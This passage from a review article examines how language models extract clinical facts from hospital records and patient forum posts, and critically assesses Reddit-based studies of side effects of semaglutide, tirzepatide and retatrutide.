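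Two of the study's four authors work for Carta Healthcare, the company that conducted it, and the other two advise the company. Carta's abstractors produced the reference standard. The company has a stake in how people compare with models on this work, although it isn't obvious which result would suit it better.

### When only the wording changes

A patient's sex and arrival time differ in many ways besides how plainly they are recorded, so comparing cases where only the wording of a fact changes is more informative.

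*Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (Stramiglio, Schimmenti and colleagues, 2025) compared stated and implied facts in non-medical text. GPT-4o wrote two short biographies of each of 10,000 people, one stating facts explicitly and the other implying them. The explicit version might call its subject "a famous television actor", while the implicit one mentioned his talent "in various television productions". A language model then answered questions about both. It gave no answer for 1.3% of the explicit biographies and 14.6% of the implicit ones. The question-answering models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect is out of date.

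*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) offers newer evidence from a medical setting. It uses physicians' questions about patient records, each in two versions. One version spells everything out, and the other leaves something for the model to recover from earlier in the conversation, such as a missing verb or what "it" refers to. Both versions have the same records and correct answers. Implicit wording lowered accuracy in 21 of 24 comparisons across models and types of omission. The questions were implicit rather than the records, but the model had to fill the same sort of gap.

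*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* tested MedGemma 3 and Llama 3.3 on hospital notes. Neither model ever extracted a value for the location of the disease or for its behavior, such as whether it had narrowed the bowel. Both variables call for clinical judgment. Yet the models did much better on the Montreal classification, a standard code for, among other things, the location and behavior of Crohn's disease. This is probably because they could copy the code when a doctor had written it down but could not work out its contents when no doctor had.

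### Diagnoses that nobody wrote down

The largest test of stated against unstated facts used emergency records. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models the information on file when a hospital admitted a patient, including vital signs, scan reports and past illnesses, and asked for the diagnoses. The reference standard was the diagnoses the hospital billed for, and the main analysis kept only those that another language model judged the record to support.

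Li and colleagues called a diagnosis explicit if its full title, or every important word in it, appeared in the record. By that test, 43% of diagnoses were explicit. The test is crude, since a record that says only "CAD" would not count as stating coronary artery disease. Some of the diagnoses counted as unstated were therefore stated in other words.

| | Stated diagnoses found | Unstated diagnoses found |
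|---|---|---|
| General models, instructions only | 37–65% (all models given only instructions) | 9–31% |
| Medical models, instructions only | included above | 3–6% |
| Small model fine-tuned on similar records | 74% | 56% |
| Clinician | 45% | 48% |

The general models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The clinician reviewed 1,000 of the same records and did about equally well on stated and inferred diagnoses, probably because a doctor who can interpret a scan report or a blood test has less need of someone else's conclusion. This result comes from only one clinician, though, and the 45% on stated diagnoses has to be read with the limits of billing codes in mind, since a doctor might reasonably leave out an old condition that the hospital billed for.

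The numbers also conflict with others in the same paper. In the main results, GPT-5.5 has a recall of 77% over all supported diagnoses. Even if it had found every stated diagnosis, it would have needed to find about 60% of the unstated ones to reach that total, but the best general model found only 31% of them in the separate analysis. The clinician's overall recall is 68%, which is too high to be an average of the clinician's separate scores, 45% and 48%. The fine-tuned model's overall recall is 54%, lower than the figure of about 64% that its separate scores imply.

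Li and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. Every automated system did worse on unstated diagnoses, so the direction of the gap is probably right, but its size is unknown until someone reconciles the figures. The conclusion that general models mostly copy diagnoses from the record is much less secure than it looks.

A smaller study, *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), tested five models on outpatient notes from a Brazilian university hospital. Metformin is a common diabetes drug, but the models occasionally failed to record diabetes when a note mentioned "regular metformin use" without naming the disease.

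In one of the notes, the patient denies having diabetes but takes metformin long term and has an HbA1c of 7%. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over recent months, and 6.5% is the usual threshold for diabetes. GPT-4o mini, Llama 8B and Qwen-32B recorded diabetes, matching the reference standard, while DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral-8x7B recorded no diabetes.

AskGLP1's instructions allow "no outside knowledge, no guesses", so under them the scoring of these answers would have been reversed. Neither codebook is wrong, because a researcher counting patients with diabetes needs the inference, while one studying what patients say about themselves should not make it. Inferring diabetes from metformin alone is also risky, because people take the drug for prediabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome too. In this note, the blood test is the stronger evidence of diabetes.

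In the same study, models sometimes missed facts that were plainly stated. Another note spelled out "hipertensão arterial sistêmica", the Portuguese for high blood pressure, and three of the five models missed it even though the prompt listed that exact term. In the cardiology notes, hypertension had the lowest average score of all 14 variables. Most of these models ran in compressed form to fit on the hospital's hardware, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat, and all are some way behind the current best models.

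### What the model has to work out

The errors in these studies involve at least six kinds of inference: cause, timing, severity, whose symptom it is, diagnoses the text doesn't state, and conclusions drawn from several passages together. Many errors involve more than one kind.

Causes are difficult to extract because a writer can state two facts without saying whether one led to the other. AskGLP1 records whether a writer stopped the drug because of a symptom. Xue and colleagues checked some of these entries and found cases where the link to the symptom was uncertain and others where stopping was only planned or advised. For example, someone might write that they felt sick for weeks and stopped when their insurance ran out. The nausea and the stopping are both explicit, but a model that links them would wrongly record a drug reaction serious enough to end treatment.

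People also tell stories out of order. Clark and Joshi (2026), in *AI-Driven Reconstruction of Online Health Narratives Using Agent-Action-Outcome Modeling*, built a program to find Reddit passages that describe an outcome before the action that led to it. Only 28% of the passages it flagged were correct matches. The program used fixed rules rather than a language model, so a current model would probably do better, but the result shows how hard it is to identify this order from surface wording alone.

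Timing errors often involve confusing an old fact with a new one. A clinician who reviewed 1,000 machine-written explanations from EarlyDx found that they tended to focus on long-standing conditions instead of the reason for the visit. For a patient with cirrhosis who arrived confused, the model gave cirrhosis as the main diagnosis, but the urgent problem was hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function caused by the failing liver. In the heart registry, arrival time was hard to determine because the triage note, the ambulance handoff and the nursing notes could each give a different time.

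It can also be unclear who has a symptom or condition. In an example from the Brazilian study, a patient denies any family history of heart disease but says that a grandfather had a heart attack. Sentences like this led to false positives, presumably in some cases because the model recorded the heart attack as the patient's own. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) reports that its models also confused patients' illnesses with their families', and what patients did with what clinicians had told them to do. Advice to stop smoking, for example, could be recorded as the patient having stopped.

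Patients rarely describe severity using the scale on the form, and even clinicians' notes often don't specify how severe a problem is. The model's accuracy was 56% both on a frailty scale and on whether a patient's circulation was unstable. Matheson and colleagues point out that the threshold for instability varies with the clinician and the style of the notes.

When a diagnosis is not stated, a model may fail to infer it, for example by not connecting metformin with diabetes, or it may assert one without evidence. In one case from EarlyDx, a model had to explain diagnoses of heart failure and anemia in a patient who was short of breath. It made a reasonable case for lung disease, then asserted heart failure and anemia without citing a test for either. All the reviewers rejected the explanation.

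In the registry study, the model scored lowest when it had to combine information from several passages. To identify why a patient came for the heart procedure, it had to combine symptoms, ECGs, a series of blood tests and the doctors' account, then pick one code from a list. It was right for three of 25 patients. In the bowel disease notes, a family history of cancer was sometimes scattered over several documents, and neither model ever extracted it.

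This problem affects short forum posts as well as hospital records. Wang and colleagues found that Reddit users often give drug doses as proportions or ranges, and a dose of "half my usual" can't be interpreted without the usual dose, which may be in a different post. AskGLP1 gives its model each post without the rest of the thread, so even a better model couldn't identify the symptom that a reply such as "same here, every single week" refers to.

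### Where people disagree as well

A model may score low on a variable that has to be inferred because it interprets the text badly or because the variable has no settled answer. Measuring how well people agree with each other on that variable helps distinguish between these explanations.

People, too, disagree on some variables. AskGLP1's annotators reached an F1 of only 0.21 on the reason for taking a GLP-1 drug, which is the clearest case. People also disagreed on the tone of posts in QuaLLM-Health. When four experts checked whether emergency records supported a diagnosis, their average kappas with one another ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. Matheson and colleagues say that frailty scores depend on the abstractor, though they did not measure agreement on the frailty scale separately.

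Xue and colleagues did not score AskGLP1's details about side effects, such as dose, duration, intensity, impact and action taken, because the annotators had recorded them too unevenly. Yet about two thirds of the Reddit side effects they analyzed include at least one detail about dose, duration, impact or action, and nobody knows how accurate those details are. Clearer annotation rules and a new round of annotation would help more than a more capable model alone, because the team would still have no reliable labels to test that model against.

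On other variables, people agree fairly well but the model falls short. One example is GPT-4o mini's identification of patients' own accounts in *Characterizing Cancer Symptom Experiences and Related Psychosocial Concerns*. The annotators mostly agreed on these, so the task usually has an answer.

The harder questions in the heart registry probably belong in this group too. The abstractors agreed on 98% of answers across all questions, which leaves roughly 85 disagreements. Even if all of these concerned clinical interpretation or timing, the abstractors would have agreed on about 87% of the answers to those questions, while the model was right on about 74%. Agreement and accuracy are different measures, and it is disputed whether the 98% is a fair standard for a model, but the gap is hard to explain by ambiguity alone.

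That reasoning fails for any single question. The abstractors could have disagreed about all 25 reasons for the procedure without moving the overall figure much below 98%. Matheson and colleagues doubt that they did, but acknowledge they would need agreement figures for each question to be sure. Two people had already answered every question independently, so keeping those figures would have taken almost no extra work.

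Models sometimes infer less than human readers do. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2 against human readers on 30 everyday sentences. The models were more cautious than people about what sentences rich in social detail implied, but less cautious about short factual sentences. None of the sentences were clinical and both models are old, but a chatty post about a family's health has more in common with the socially detailed sentences, so a human annotator might well read more into it than a model would.

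When the question is how a patient feels, a model's answer can also be checked against the patient's own. *Extracting Quality-of-Life Information of Patients Diagnosed With Breast Cancer* uses forum posts by people who had completed standard questionnaires about their symptoms and daily lives. It scores 11 models against the questionnaire answers, so the result doesn't depend on how an annotator interprets "awful". But people leave things out of their posts. Someone who reports severe fatigue on the questionnaire may have written only about hair loss, and neither a person nor a model could identify the fatigue from that.

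## Controlled tests of slang, negation, missing information and repeated runs

A controlled test changes one thing in a text and keeps the rest the same. In the invented post about Zepbound, for example, misspelling "queasy" as "quesy" should not affect the completed form, but changing "I got queasy" to "I never got queasy" should remove the side effect from it. A researcher makes many such pairs, runs the model on both versions of each, and counts how often the answer changes when it shouldn't or stays the same when it should change.

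Models can give different answers to exactly the same text, so researchers need to compare how often answers change after an edit with how often they change when the same text is run again. If answers change in 12% of edited pairs and 5% of identical pairs, the edit accounts for about seven percentage points.

### Identical runs

Kouzy and colleagues ran their final prompt five times on their 100 entries about GLP-1 drugs and cancer. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. On average, two runs matched 95% of the time. Variables with clear cues in the text were highly consistent, and most of the variation was in variables that needed inference.

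If the 95% refers to single answers and the mismatches fell at random across 13 variables, about half the entries would have at least one answer that differed between two runs (1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49). The real share is probably lower because the mismatches cluster, but clustering also means that one column can vary between runs even when the table looks stable overall.

In AskGLP1, two identical runs of the MedDRA coding step disagreed on 3.2% of phrases. Xue and colleagues compared that figure with the effect of giving the model twenty candidate terms instead of ten. The model chose one of the added terms for 3.4% of 1,000 phrases, so the longer list seems to make little difference. The comparison is rough, since a repeat run can only choose from the same list.

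High agreement between runs is also compatible with being wrong every time. A program that always answers "self" agrees with itself perfectly.

### Negated and speculative side effects

The older negation tests used small fine-tuned models. *Increasing Adverse Drug Events extraction robustness on social media* (Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues, 2022) tested four BERT-family models on 73 real tweets that denied a side effect and 73 that only speculated about one. A typical denial was "Metoprolol is NOT known to cause hypokalemia" (low potassium). The models should have extracted nothing, but they extracted 61 to 90 side effects from the denials and 42 to 57 from the speculative tweets, depending on the model.

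To reduce these false extractions, Scaboro and colleagues had volunteers rewrite 260 tweets that reported side effects so that they denied the effect or cast doubt on it. For example, "#restlesslegs #quetiapine" became "no #restlesslegs for me on #quetiapine". After training on these tweets as well, the best model made about 15 false extractions from the denials instead of 61, but its recall for real side effects fell from 73% to 68%. Adding separate programs to detect negation and speculation removed more false extractions but cut recall to 52%. The team considers missed reports tolerable in a study that pools thousands of posts, but not in one patient's record.

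MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*, wrote sentence templates with slots for a drug and a symptom, so that each template determined the correct label. They tested two fine-tuned models with nearly equal F1 scores on ordinary posts (0.698 and 0.700).

| Test | Example | BioRedditBERT correct | XLM-RoBERTa correct |
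|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect denied | "I am taking zoloft without suffering from acid reflux" | 92% | 94% |
| Negation word that doesn't deny the side effect | "That's not true, I took zoloft and encountered Insomnia" | 60% | 41% |
| Symptom after the drug | "Before having acid reflux, I was put on zoloft" | 48% | 25% |
| Welcome effect, which doesn't count as a side effect | Weight loss in someone trying to lose weight | 7.5% | 5.8% |

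Both models did well on plain denials and worse when the negation word had nothing to do with the symptom. They may have learned to treat a word like "not" as enough to rule out a side effect. The evidence for this is stronger for XLM-RoBERTa than for BioRedditBERT, which found 60% of side effects when the negation was unrelated, not far below the 68% it found in ordinary tweets. The models may have learned this shortcut from 246 training tweets that Scaboro and colleagues had edited to deny side effects, but MacPhail and colleagues did not test this by training a version without those tweets.

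The failure on welcome effects would be serious for GLP-1 drugs, since people often take them to lose weight. But the cases these tests cover are rare in the models' training tweets. In a sample of 1,000, annotators found eight tweets that involved the order of events, one with a negated side effect and one with a welcome effect. A model could therefore fail every negation test with almost no effect on its overall score.

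Newer systems put such rules in the prompt. AskGLP1's instructions exclude symptoms that the writer denies, fears or only imagines, along with expected weight loss. Xue and colleagues did not score these cases separately, but precision for side effects on Reddit was 0.88, so such errors made up at most about 12% of the side effects extracted. Running MacPhail's templates through a current model would take little effort and would show how much of the old weakness remains.

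### Slang

In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) tested models on slang that none of them could have seen before. They took 160 tweets containing ambiguous words such as "smack" and "blues", half of them about opioids, and replaced each of these words with a Pokémon name. GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had each classified at least 90% of the original tweets correctly. After the swap, their average accuracy was 78%.

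Almost all the errors were misses. Precision averaged 0.98 and recall 0.59, so a typical model missed about 33 of the 80 opioid tweets and wrongly flagged about one other tweet. The models evidently depend on familiar words as well as context. But Pokémon names already have a meaning, so a model may have taken some tweets to be about the game. Carpenter and colleagues also counted "unsure" as "no", so some of the misses may have been reasonable caution.

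The models did better with real slang. Among 5,895 tweets containing "smack", GPT-5 found 25 of the 28 that were about opioids. Its five false positives were all tweets the annotator had marked "unsure". In another test, all four models flagged a tweet that the annotator had wrongly labelled as unrelated. The tweet mentioned "actavis", a former maker of codeine cough syrup. These tests cover only finding relevant tweets, the step before extracting details from them.

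### Typing errors, hedged language and dialect

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) measures how nine kinds of edit to 147 AskDocs posts and 61 cancer cases affected models' care recommendations. It does not test extraction. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, answered each patient's question. Llama 3 8B, also one of the four, then labelled whether each answer advised managing at home, seeing a clinician, or using a resource such as a test. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often recommendations changed after an edit than between repeat runs on the original text.

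| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Hedged language ("maybe", "kind of") | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Extra spaces are not a clinical reason to change anyone's care. Overall accuracy on these cases did not change, but wrong advice to manage at home rose by about four points on average.

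A model could identify the same symptoms in both versions and weigh them differently, so these numbers are not necessarily error rates for reading patient messages. Some of the edits would also be unsuitable for testing extraction because they can change the correct answer. Under AskGLP1's rules, for example, a symptom hedged with "maybe it's the shot" is not listed as a side effect. Typing errors and lower case normally don't change the correct answer, so adding them to posts that annotators have already labelled would measure their effect on extraction directly.

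The study did not test dialect. It used typing errors and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English, but random typos are a poor substitute for the mistakes of someone writing in a second language, who may choose the wrong word for a symptom or translate an idiom literally. Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier work in which models associated African American English with stereotypes, but that isn't evidence about extraction either.

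In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked four models and 36 medical students the same three care questions about original and rewritten cases. They conclude that changes of style and gender affected the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to the other. The measure is misleading here because the models almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests. A model that always answered "no" would score zero, the same as one that answered at random, even though its answers never changed. Counting changed answers would have been a fairer comparison.

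### When the text has no answer

Patients leave out most of what a clinical form asks for, so a model that fills gaps with guesses can introduce many errors. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) had models extract details from news reports on terrorism, such as the number of people wounded. When the information was absent, most models answered "not available" only about a quarter of the time and otherwise gave a value. About half of their "not available" answers were wrong, because the experts had found a value. The models are old and the reports are not clinical, so these rates may not apply to patient posts.

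Allowing a model to abstain does not ensure that it will. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on medical multiple-choice questions for which the correct answer was unavailable, and offered "insufficient information" as an option. GPT-4o did best, choosing that option 38% of the time. Multiple-choice questions may encourage guessing more than forms do, but the model in the heart registry study was also allowed to decline and rarely did.

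More specific instructions may help models distinguish a denial from missing information. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) uses a prompt for hospital discharge summaries that allows three answers. "Yes" requires positive evidence, "no" requires an explicit denial such as "patient denies alcohol use", and "not documented" applies when the summary doesn't mention the topic. Without the third answer, a patient whose notes never mention alcohol could be recorded as a non-drinker.

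AskGLP1's model invented no ages or sexes in the test posts, and *Infherno* (2025), which describes a system for turning clinical notes into standardised records, reports minimal fabrication, though recall varied between models. AskGLP1's result could come from its strict rule, its newer model or the simplicity of those two fields. Isolating the rule's effect would require running the same model on the same posts with and without it.

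### What a quotation check catches

Requiring a supporting quotation is another way to discourage models from inventing information. AskGLP1's wording check removed only 0.15% of relations, yet about 12% of the side effects extracted from Reddit had no match in the reference standard, so nearly all the errors must have passed the check.

These errors passed because the program only compares words. A model could quote the post accurately and still list pancreatitis, which the writer only feared, as a side effect. It could make the same mistake with a symptom that the writer denies or had before taking the drug. To catch these errors, someone has to read the sentence and check whether the writer had the symptom and linked it to the drug.

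The 0.15% figure may still understate the benefit of asking for quotations, because it leaves out errors that a second attempt corrected and any that the instruction to copy the writer's words prevented. Counting the prevented errors would require running the model without that instruction.

A quotation check also cannot find omissions, because a side effect that the model missed has no quotation to inspect. A second model may not catch them either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models that compared clinical notes with consultation transcripts were, with one exception, near chance at spotting what the notes had left out. The paper suggests this is because the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check.

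Strictly requiring matching words can also reject correct answers for inferential variables. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) found that counting every unstated claim in a clinical note as an invention greatly exaggerated the invention rate, because many of the claims were sound medical inferences. For these variables, it would be more sensible to require the model to cite its evidence, such as a blood test and a prescription, and have a person judge whether that evidence supports the diagnosis.

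### What artificial edits leave out

When a model's answers change more often after an edit than between repeat runs, the edit is very likely the cause, at least for that model, prompt and set of texts. Comparing different posts can't establish this. But it often remains unclear why the edit changed the answers, as with the Pokémon names. These tests also don't measure the error rate on real posts, because the researcher decides how many of the test texts contain a negation or a typo.

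Edited text also differs from what patients write. MacPhail's templates contain no hashtags or misspellings, and some sentences are stilted, such as "After taking cymbalta, I had weight gain". Every template about an unwelcome effect includes the word "problem", so a model could pass that test by detecting one word. Rewrites by a language model are less rigid but harder to control. In *The Medium is the Message*, Llama 3 8B wrote the colourful and hedged versions and was also one of the models tested. Its colourful AskDocs posts were about 10% longer than the originals, so length changed along with tone.

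These difficulties tend to occur together in real posts. A frightened patient typing on a phone in a second language may misspell the drug, choose an odd word for the symptom and forget to say when it began. Adding typos to a post by a fluent, careful writer reproduces only the misspelling.

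## What population-scale studies of posts have found

In 2026, two teams used language models to search very large collections of Reddit posts about weight-loss drugs for complaints that recur across thousands of people. Both found the well-known side effects, and one also found complaints that the drugs' trials had not revealed. It is much less clear whether the drugs caused those complaints.

### Semaglutide and tirzepatide

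The study that drew the most attention, *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities*, appeared in *Nature Health* in April 2026. Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues (2026) collected 410,198 Reddit posts and comments from May 2019 to June 2025 that named semaglutide (Ozempic, Wegovy, Rybelsus) or tirzepatide (Mounjaro, Zepbound), or used one of many misspellings such as "ozempick". The posts came from nine forums, some about the drugs and others about dieting or fasting in general.

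GPT-4o-mini identified users who were taking or had taken one of the drugs. This left 172,679 posts by 67,008 users. GPT-4.1-mini then listed the side effects in those posts and matched them to MedDRA terms. It found at least one side effect for 29,172 users, or 43.5%.

The team checked each step by hand on 100 random posts:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding posts that report personal use | 86% of true cases found, 96% of other posts correctly rejected |
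| Identifying the drug | precision 95%, recall 98% |
| Extracting side effects | precision 87%, recall 97% |

The Penn team's recall for side effects is well above AskGLP1's 78% on Reddit, even though the team used an older model. The two codebooks differ, which may explain some of the gap. The checks may also have differed. AskGLP1's annotators labelled posts without seeing the model's answers, whereas Sehgal and colleagues describe only a "manual evaluation". Someone checking a list made by the model can easily overlook what the model missed.

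Among users who reported at least one side effect, 36.9% mentioned nausea, the most common complaint. Between 15% and 17% mentioned each of fatigue, vomiting and constipation, and 12.6% mentioned diarrhea. About 16% of all 67,008 users mentioned nausea.

The two new signals, reproductive symptoms and temperature complaints, were much smaller. Reproductive symptoms, mostly menstrual, appeared in the posts of 1,142 users, just under 4% of those who reported a side effect. They included bleeding between periods (266 users), heavy bleeding (261) and irregular cycles (211). The temperature complaints were chills (332), feeling cold (183), hot flushes (151) and fever (139).

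Sehgal and colleagues suggest how the drugs might produce both menstrual and temperature-related symptoms. The drugs are thought to reduce food intake partly through the hypothalamus, a brain region that also helps regulate the menstrual cycle. For the temperature symptoms, the researchers point to the hormone glucagon, which is associated with greater heat production. This explanation is weaker because neither semaglutide nor tirzepatide activates the glucagon receptor.

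### What critics and the authors say about these signals

A detailed critique appeared on the open-review site PREreview (2026) in March, when the study was still a preprint. Its main objection is that losing weight or eating much less can disturb periods and make people feel cold, whichever drug is involved. Sehgal and colleagues accept that weight loss itself may explain the symptoms and call their findings hypotheses that need confirmation.

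The study has no comparison group, but one could have been drawn from forums in its collection such as r/loseit, r/keto and r/fasting, where many people lose weight without these drugs. If women losing weight without the drugs complain about their periods as often as women taking them, there is little reason to attribute the complaints to the drugs. The comparison would be imperfect, since people on a new medicine watch for side effects and dieters may not, but it would be far more informative than a percentage alone.

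The reviewer also asks for the rate among women, because the 4% includes men in the denominator. If half the users with side effects were women, the rate would be nearly 8%. The first prompt instructed the model to record gender and weight lost whenever a post disclosed them, so the team could have tried both this calculation and a comparison by weight loss for the users who gave those details. The team does say that users reported dose and length of treatment too inconsistently for analysis.

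Another objection, which seems right, is that the accuracy check barely tested reproductive symptoms. If each of the 1,142 users mentioned a reproductive symptom in one post, a random sample of 100 personal-use posts would contain, on average, fewer than one such mention. The 87% precision therefore reflects almost entirely how well the model handled nausea, fatigue and other common complaints. Reading a few hundred of the posts behind the menstrual signal would take a day or two and show whether the model had understood them.

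Some objections in the critique are less convincing. One is that the team did not correct for testing many symptoms at once, but the team ran no significance tests. The underlying concern is still fair, since anyone who looks through a long list of symptoms will find some that seem surprising. Another objection is that the method mainly captures users who report symptoms, but more than half of the users reported none, and the first worked example in the prompt is a post about a pharmacy shortage.

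Several of the reviewer's figures are also wrong. The critique gives hair loss as 21.4% and fatigue as 27.8%, while the study reports 3.1% and 16.7%. The reviewer disclosed using generative AI to come up with ideas for the review. The argument about weight loss doesn't depend on the incorrect figures.

The two sides disagree most about what should happen next. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that future trials use validated questionnaires to ask about fatigue and menstrual changes, and say the findings may also inform drug labels. The reviewer considers any mention of labels premature. The questionnaires are the better-supported recommendation, since the researchers say their data cannot establish cause.

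### Unapproved retatrutide

The same group then studied retatrutide, an experimental drug that activates the glucagon receptor as well as the two receptors that tirzepatide acts on. No regulator has approved it, but online sellers offer it, often labelled "For Research Use Only", according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Forschende analysieren Nebenwirkungs-Profil von Retatrutid anhand von Social Media Posts* (2026).

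Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues (2026) first released the study as a preprint, *Self-Reported Side Effects Among Reddit Users Taking Unapproved Retatrutide*, and published it in *JAMA Network Open* in October. The model identified 13,589 people who reported current use. Of these, 7,823 reported at least one symptom, not counting expected effects such as weight loss and reduced appetite.

*Побочные эффекты ретатрутида в Reddit не совпали с результатами испытаний* (Лищук, 2026), a report for the Russian science site N+1, describes a study of retatrutide side effects on Reddit that used GPT-5.4-nano and covered 148,640 posts and comments from 27 forums. Among users with a symptom, the most common was increased appetite (17.1%), followed by fatigue (15.2%), increased energy (12.4%) and nausea (11.6%).

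Increased appetite is an unexpected side effect to find at the top of the list for a drug that suppresses appetite. In the group's earlier study, only 1.9% of users with side effects reported it. The change of model might explain part of the difference, and running the same model on both collections would test that. The drug may also have suppressed appetite less than some users expected. For example, someone who switched from tirzepatide and felt hungry again could be counted as having increased appetite, even though the new drug was still suppressing it, but less than tirzepatide had.

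The exclusions also affected the results. The team removed reduced appetite as an expected effect but kept increased appetite, so the table omits people whose appetite the drug reduced as intended but includes those for whom it did the opposite. AskGLP1's instructions never count hunger or cravings as side effects, whether new or returning, so that system would not have reported increased appetite from the same posts.

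Nausea can be much less common in posts than in trials. *Retatrutide as a Unimolecular GIP/GLP-1/Glucagon Receptor Tri-Agonist* reports that in a large phase 3 trial, 28.6% to 42.4% of participants on retatrutide had nausea, depending on dose, compared with 14.8% on placebo. Among the Reddit users, 11.6% of those with a symptom reported nausea. That is roughly 907 people, or 6.7% of everyone who reported current use, which is less than half the placebo rate.

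Forum posts about retatrutide bought online can understate how often users have nausea. Trial staff follow every participant and record adverse events, while forum users mention nausea only if they think it is worth mentioning. Those who have used similar drugs may consider it too ordinary to write about.

After the April study, the team said that finding well-known effects such as nausea supported their approach, Penn Today reported. Finding them does show that the pipeline can pick up what people write. But if agreement with trials is evidence for the method, the retatrutide study's disagreement with them should also be considered when judging it. The disagreement could come from the product, the users or the way people write, and the posts cannot show which.

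### How Reddit compares with official reports

Xue and colleagues compared AskGLP1's results with FAERS, the FDA's database of adverse event reports. The comparison covered 295,786 FAERS reports, along with 137,784 Reddit posts and 1,767 WebMD reviews that mentioned a side effect. Nausea, vomiting, diarrhea, constipation and fatigue were among the ten most reported side effects in all three sources.

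Beyond these, the order of complaints was very different between Reddit and FAERS. Rank correlation is 1 when two sources put complaints in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. It was 0.92 between Reddit and WebMD but only 0.21 between Reddit and FAERS. Fatigue appeared in 14.1% of Reddit posts and 3.4% of FAERS reports, while high blood glucose appeared in 0.04% of posts and 6.0% of reports. Pancreatitis and pain at the injection site also had larger shares in FAERS.

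The choice of complaints probably exaggerates the contrast. The comparison covers 55 complaints that each reached 1% in at least one source. That rule excludes complaints that are rare everywhere, on which all the sources would roughly agree. It also includes complaints that are common only in FAERS. These rank low on both Reddit and WebMD, which raises the correlation between those two. The contrast is too large to be explained by this selection alone, but 0.21 does not measure how similar the full lists are.

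The codebook may also contribute. AskGLP1's instructions tell the model to leave out complaints that the drug isn't working, and a person with diabetes whose blood sugar rises may well describe the problem as the drug not working. FAERS can record the same event as high blood glucose.

Xue and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only FAERS reports from consumers, so differences between patients and professionals do not fully explain it. People seem to write different things when they file a report than when they talk to others on the same drug. For example, a forum is a natural place to complain of being tired all the time, but few people would file a government report about it.

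FAERS does capture fatigue, which appears in about 10,000 of its reports (3.4%). The posts give a better idea of how prominent fatigue is in patients' own accounts, but they do not show that it is four times as common as FAERS implies, because neither source counts the people who took the drug and had nothing to report.

FAERS has data problems of its own. In the processed version the FDA offers to software developers, the standardized brand field lists 99.8% of Ozempic entries as Rybelsus, a tablet with the same ingredient. Xue and colleagues avoided this by using the product names reporters had entered.

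### Why two pipelines agree that tirzepatide causes less nausea

Both teams compared semaglutide with tirzepatide. The supplement to *Self-reported side effects of semaglutide and tirzepatide in online communities* gives figures for users who mentioned only one of the drugs. AskGLP1's figures are shares of posts.

| Side effect | Penn: semaglutide | Penn: tirzepatide | AskGLP1: semaglutide | AskGLP1: tirzepatide |
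|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 39.4% | 28.6% | 38.3% | 29.1% |
| Vomiting | 18.0% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Reduced appetite | 11.1% | 11.9% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| Insomnia | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Feeling cold | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Malaise (feeling unwell) | 1.7% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 6.2% |

The two studies' nausea figures match closely, even though they used different models, prompts and rules, and one counted people while the other counted posts. But they disagree about which drug has more reported malaise, and AskGLP1's malaise figures are several times higher, most likely because the studies coded vague words such as "sick" differently.

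The agreement on nausea makes it unlikely that a quirk of one model produced the gap. It is good evidence that Reddit users who report side effects of semaglutide mention nausea more often than those who report side effects of tirzepatide. But Xue and colleagues point out that trials comparing the two drugs directly found similar rates of nausea.

Those trials assigned people to a drug at random, so the two groups should have been alike in everything else. Reddit users took one drug or the other because of their diagnosis, their insurance, what was in stock, or their experience with an earlier drug. Running a second pipeline on the same kind of posts does not remove any of these differences.

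The two studies' samples also overlap. Three forums, r/mounjaro, r/ozempic and r/Semaglutide, appear in both and supplied 44% of the posts AskGLP1 started with, so many of the same people must be in both datasets. WebMD reviews are a better check, and they show the same gap. Among reviewers who reported side effects, 47.0% of those on semaglutide and 31.0% of those on tirzepatide reported nausea. But WebMD reviewers also chose to write, and they were not assigned to a drug.

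The way both teams calculate percentages could create a gap as well. They divide by the people or posts that report a side effect, rather than by everyone taking the drug. The numbers below are invented:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| People taking the drug | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who write about nausea | 200 | 200 |
| People who write about any side effect | 500 | 700 |
| Nausea as a share of people with a side effect | 40% | 29% |

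Two drugs can cause nausea equally often, yet nausea will make up a smaller share of users reporting side effects on one drug if more of its users report only other problems, such as itching or poor sleep. This may partly explain the gap in nausea for tirzepatide, since insomnia and feeling cold have larger shares for that drug in both studies. The Penn study gives the number of users with side effects for each drug but not the total number of users, which is needed to calculate how much of the gap would disappear.

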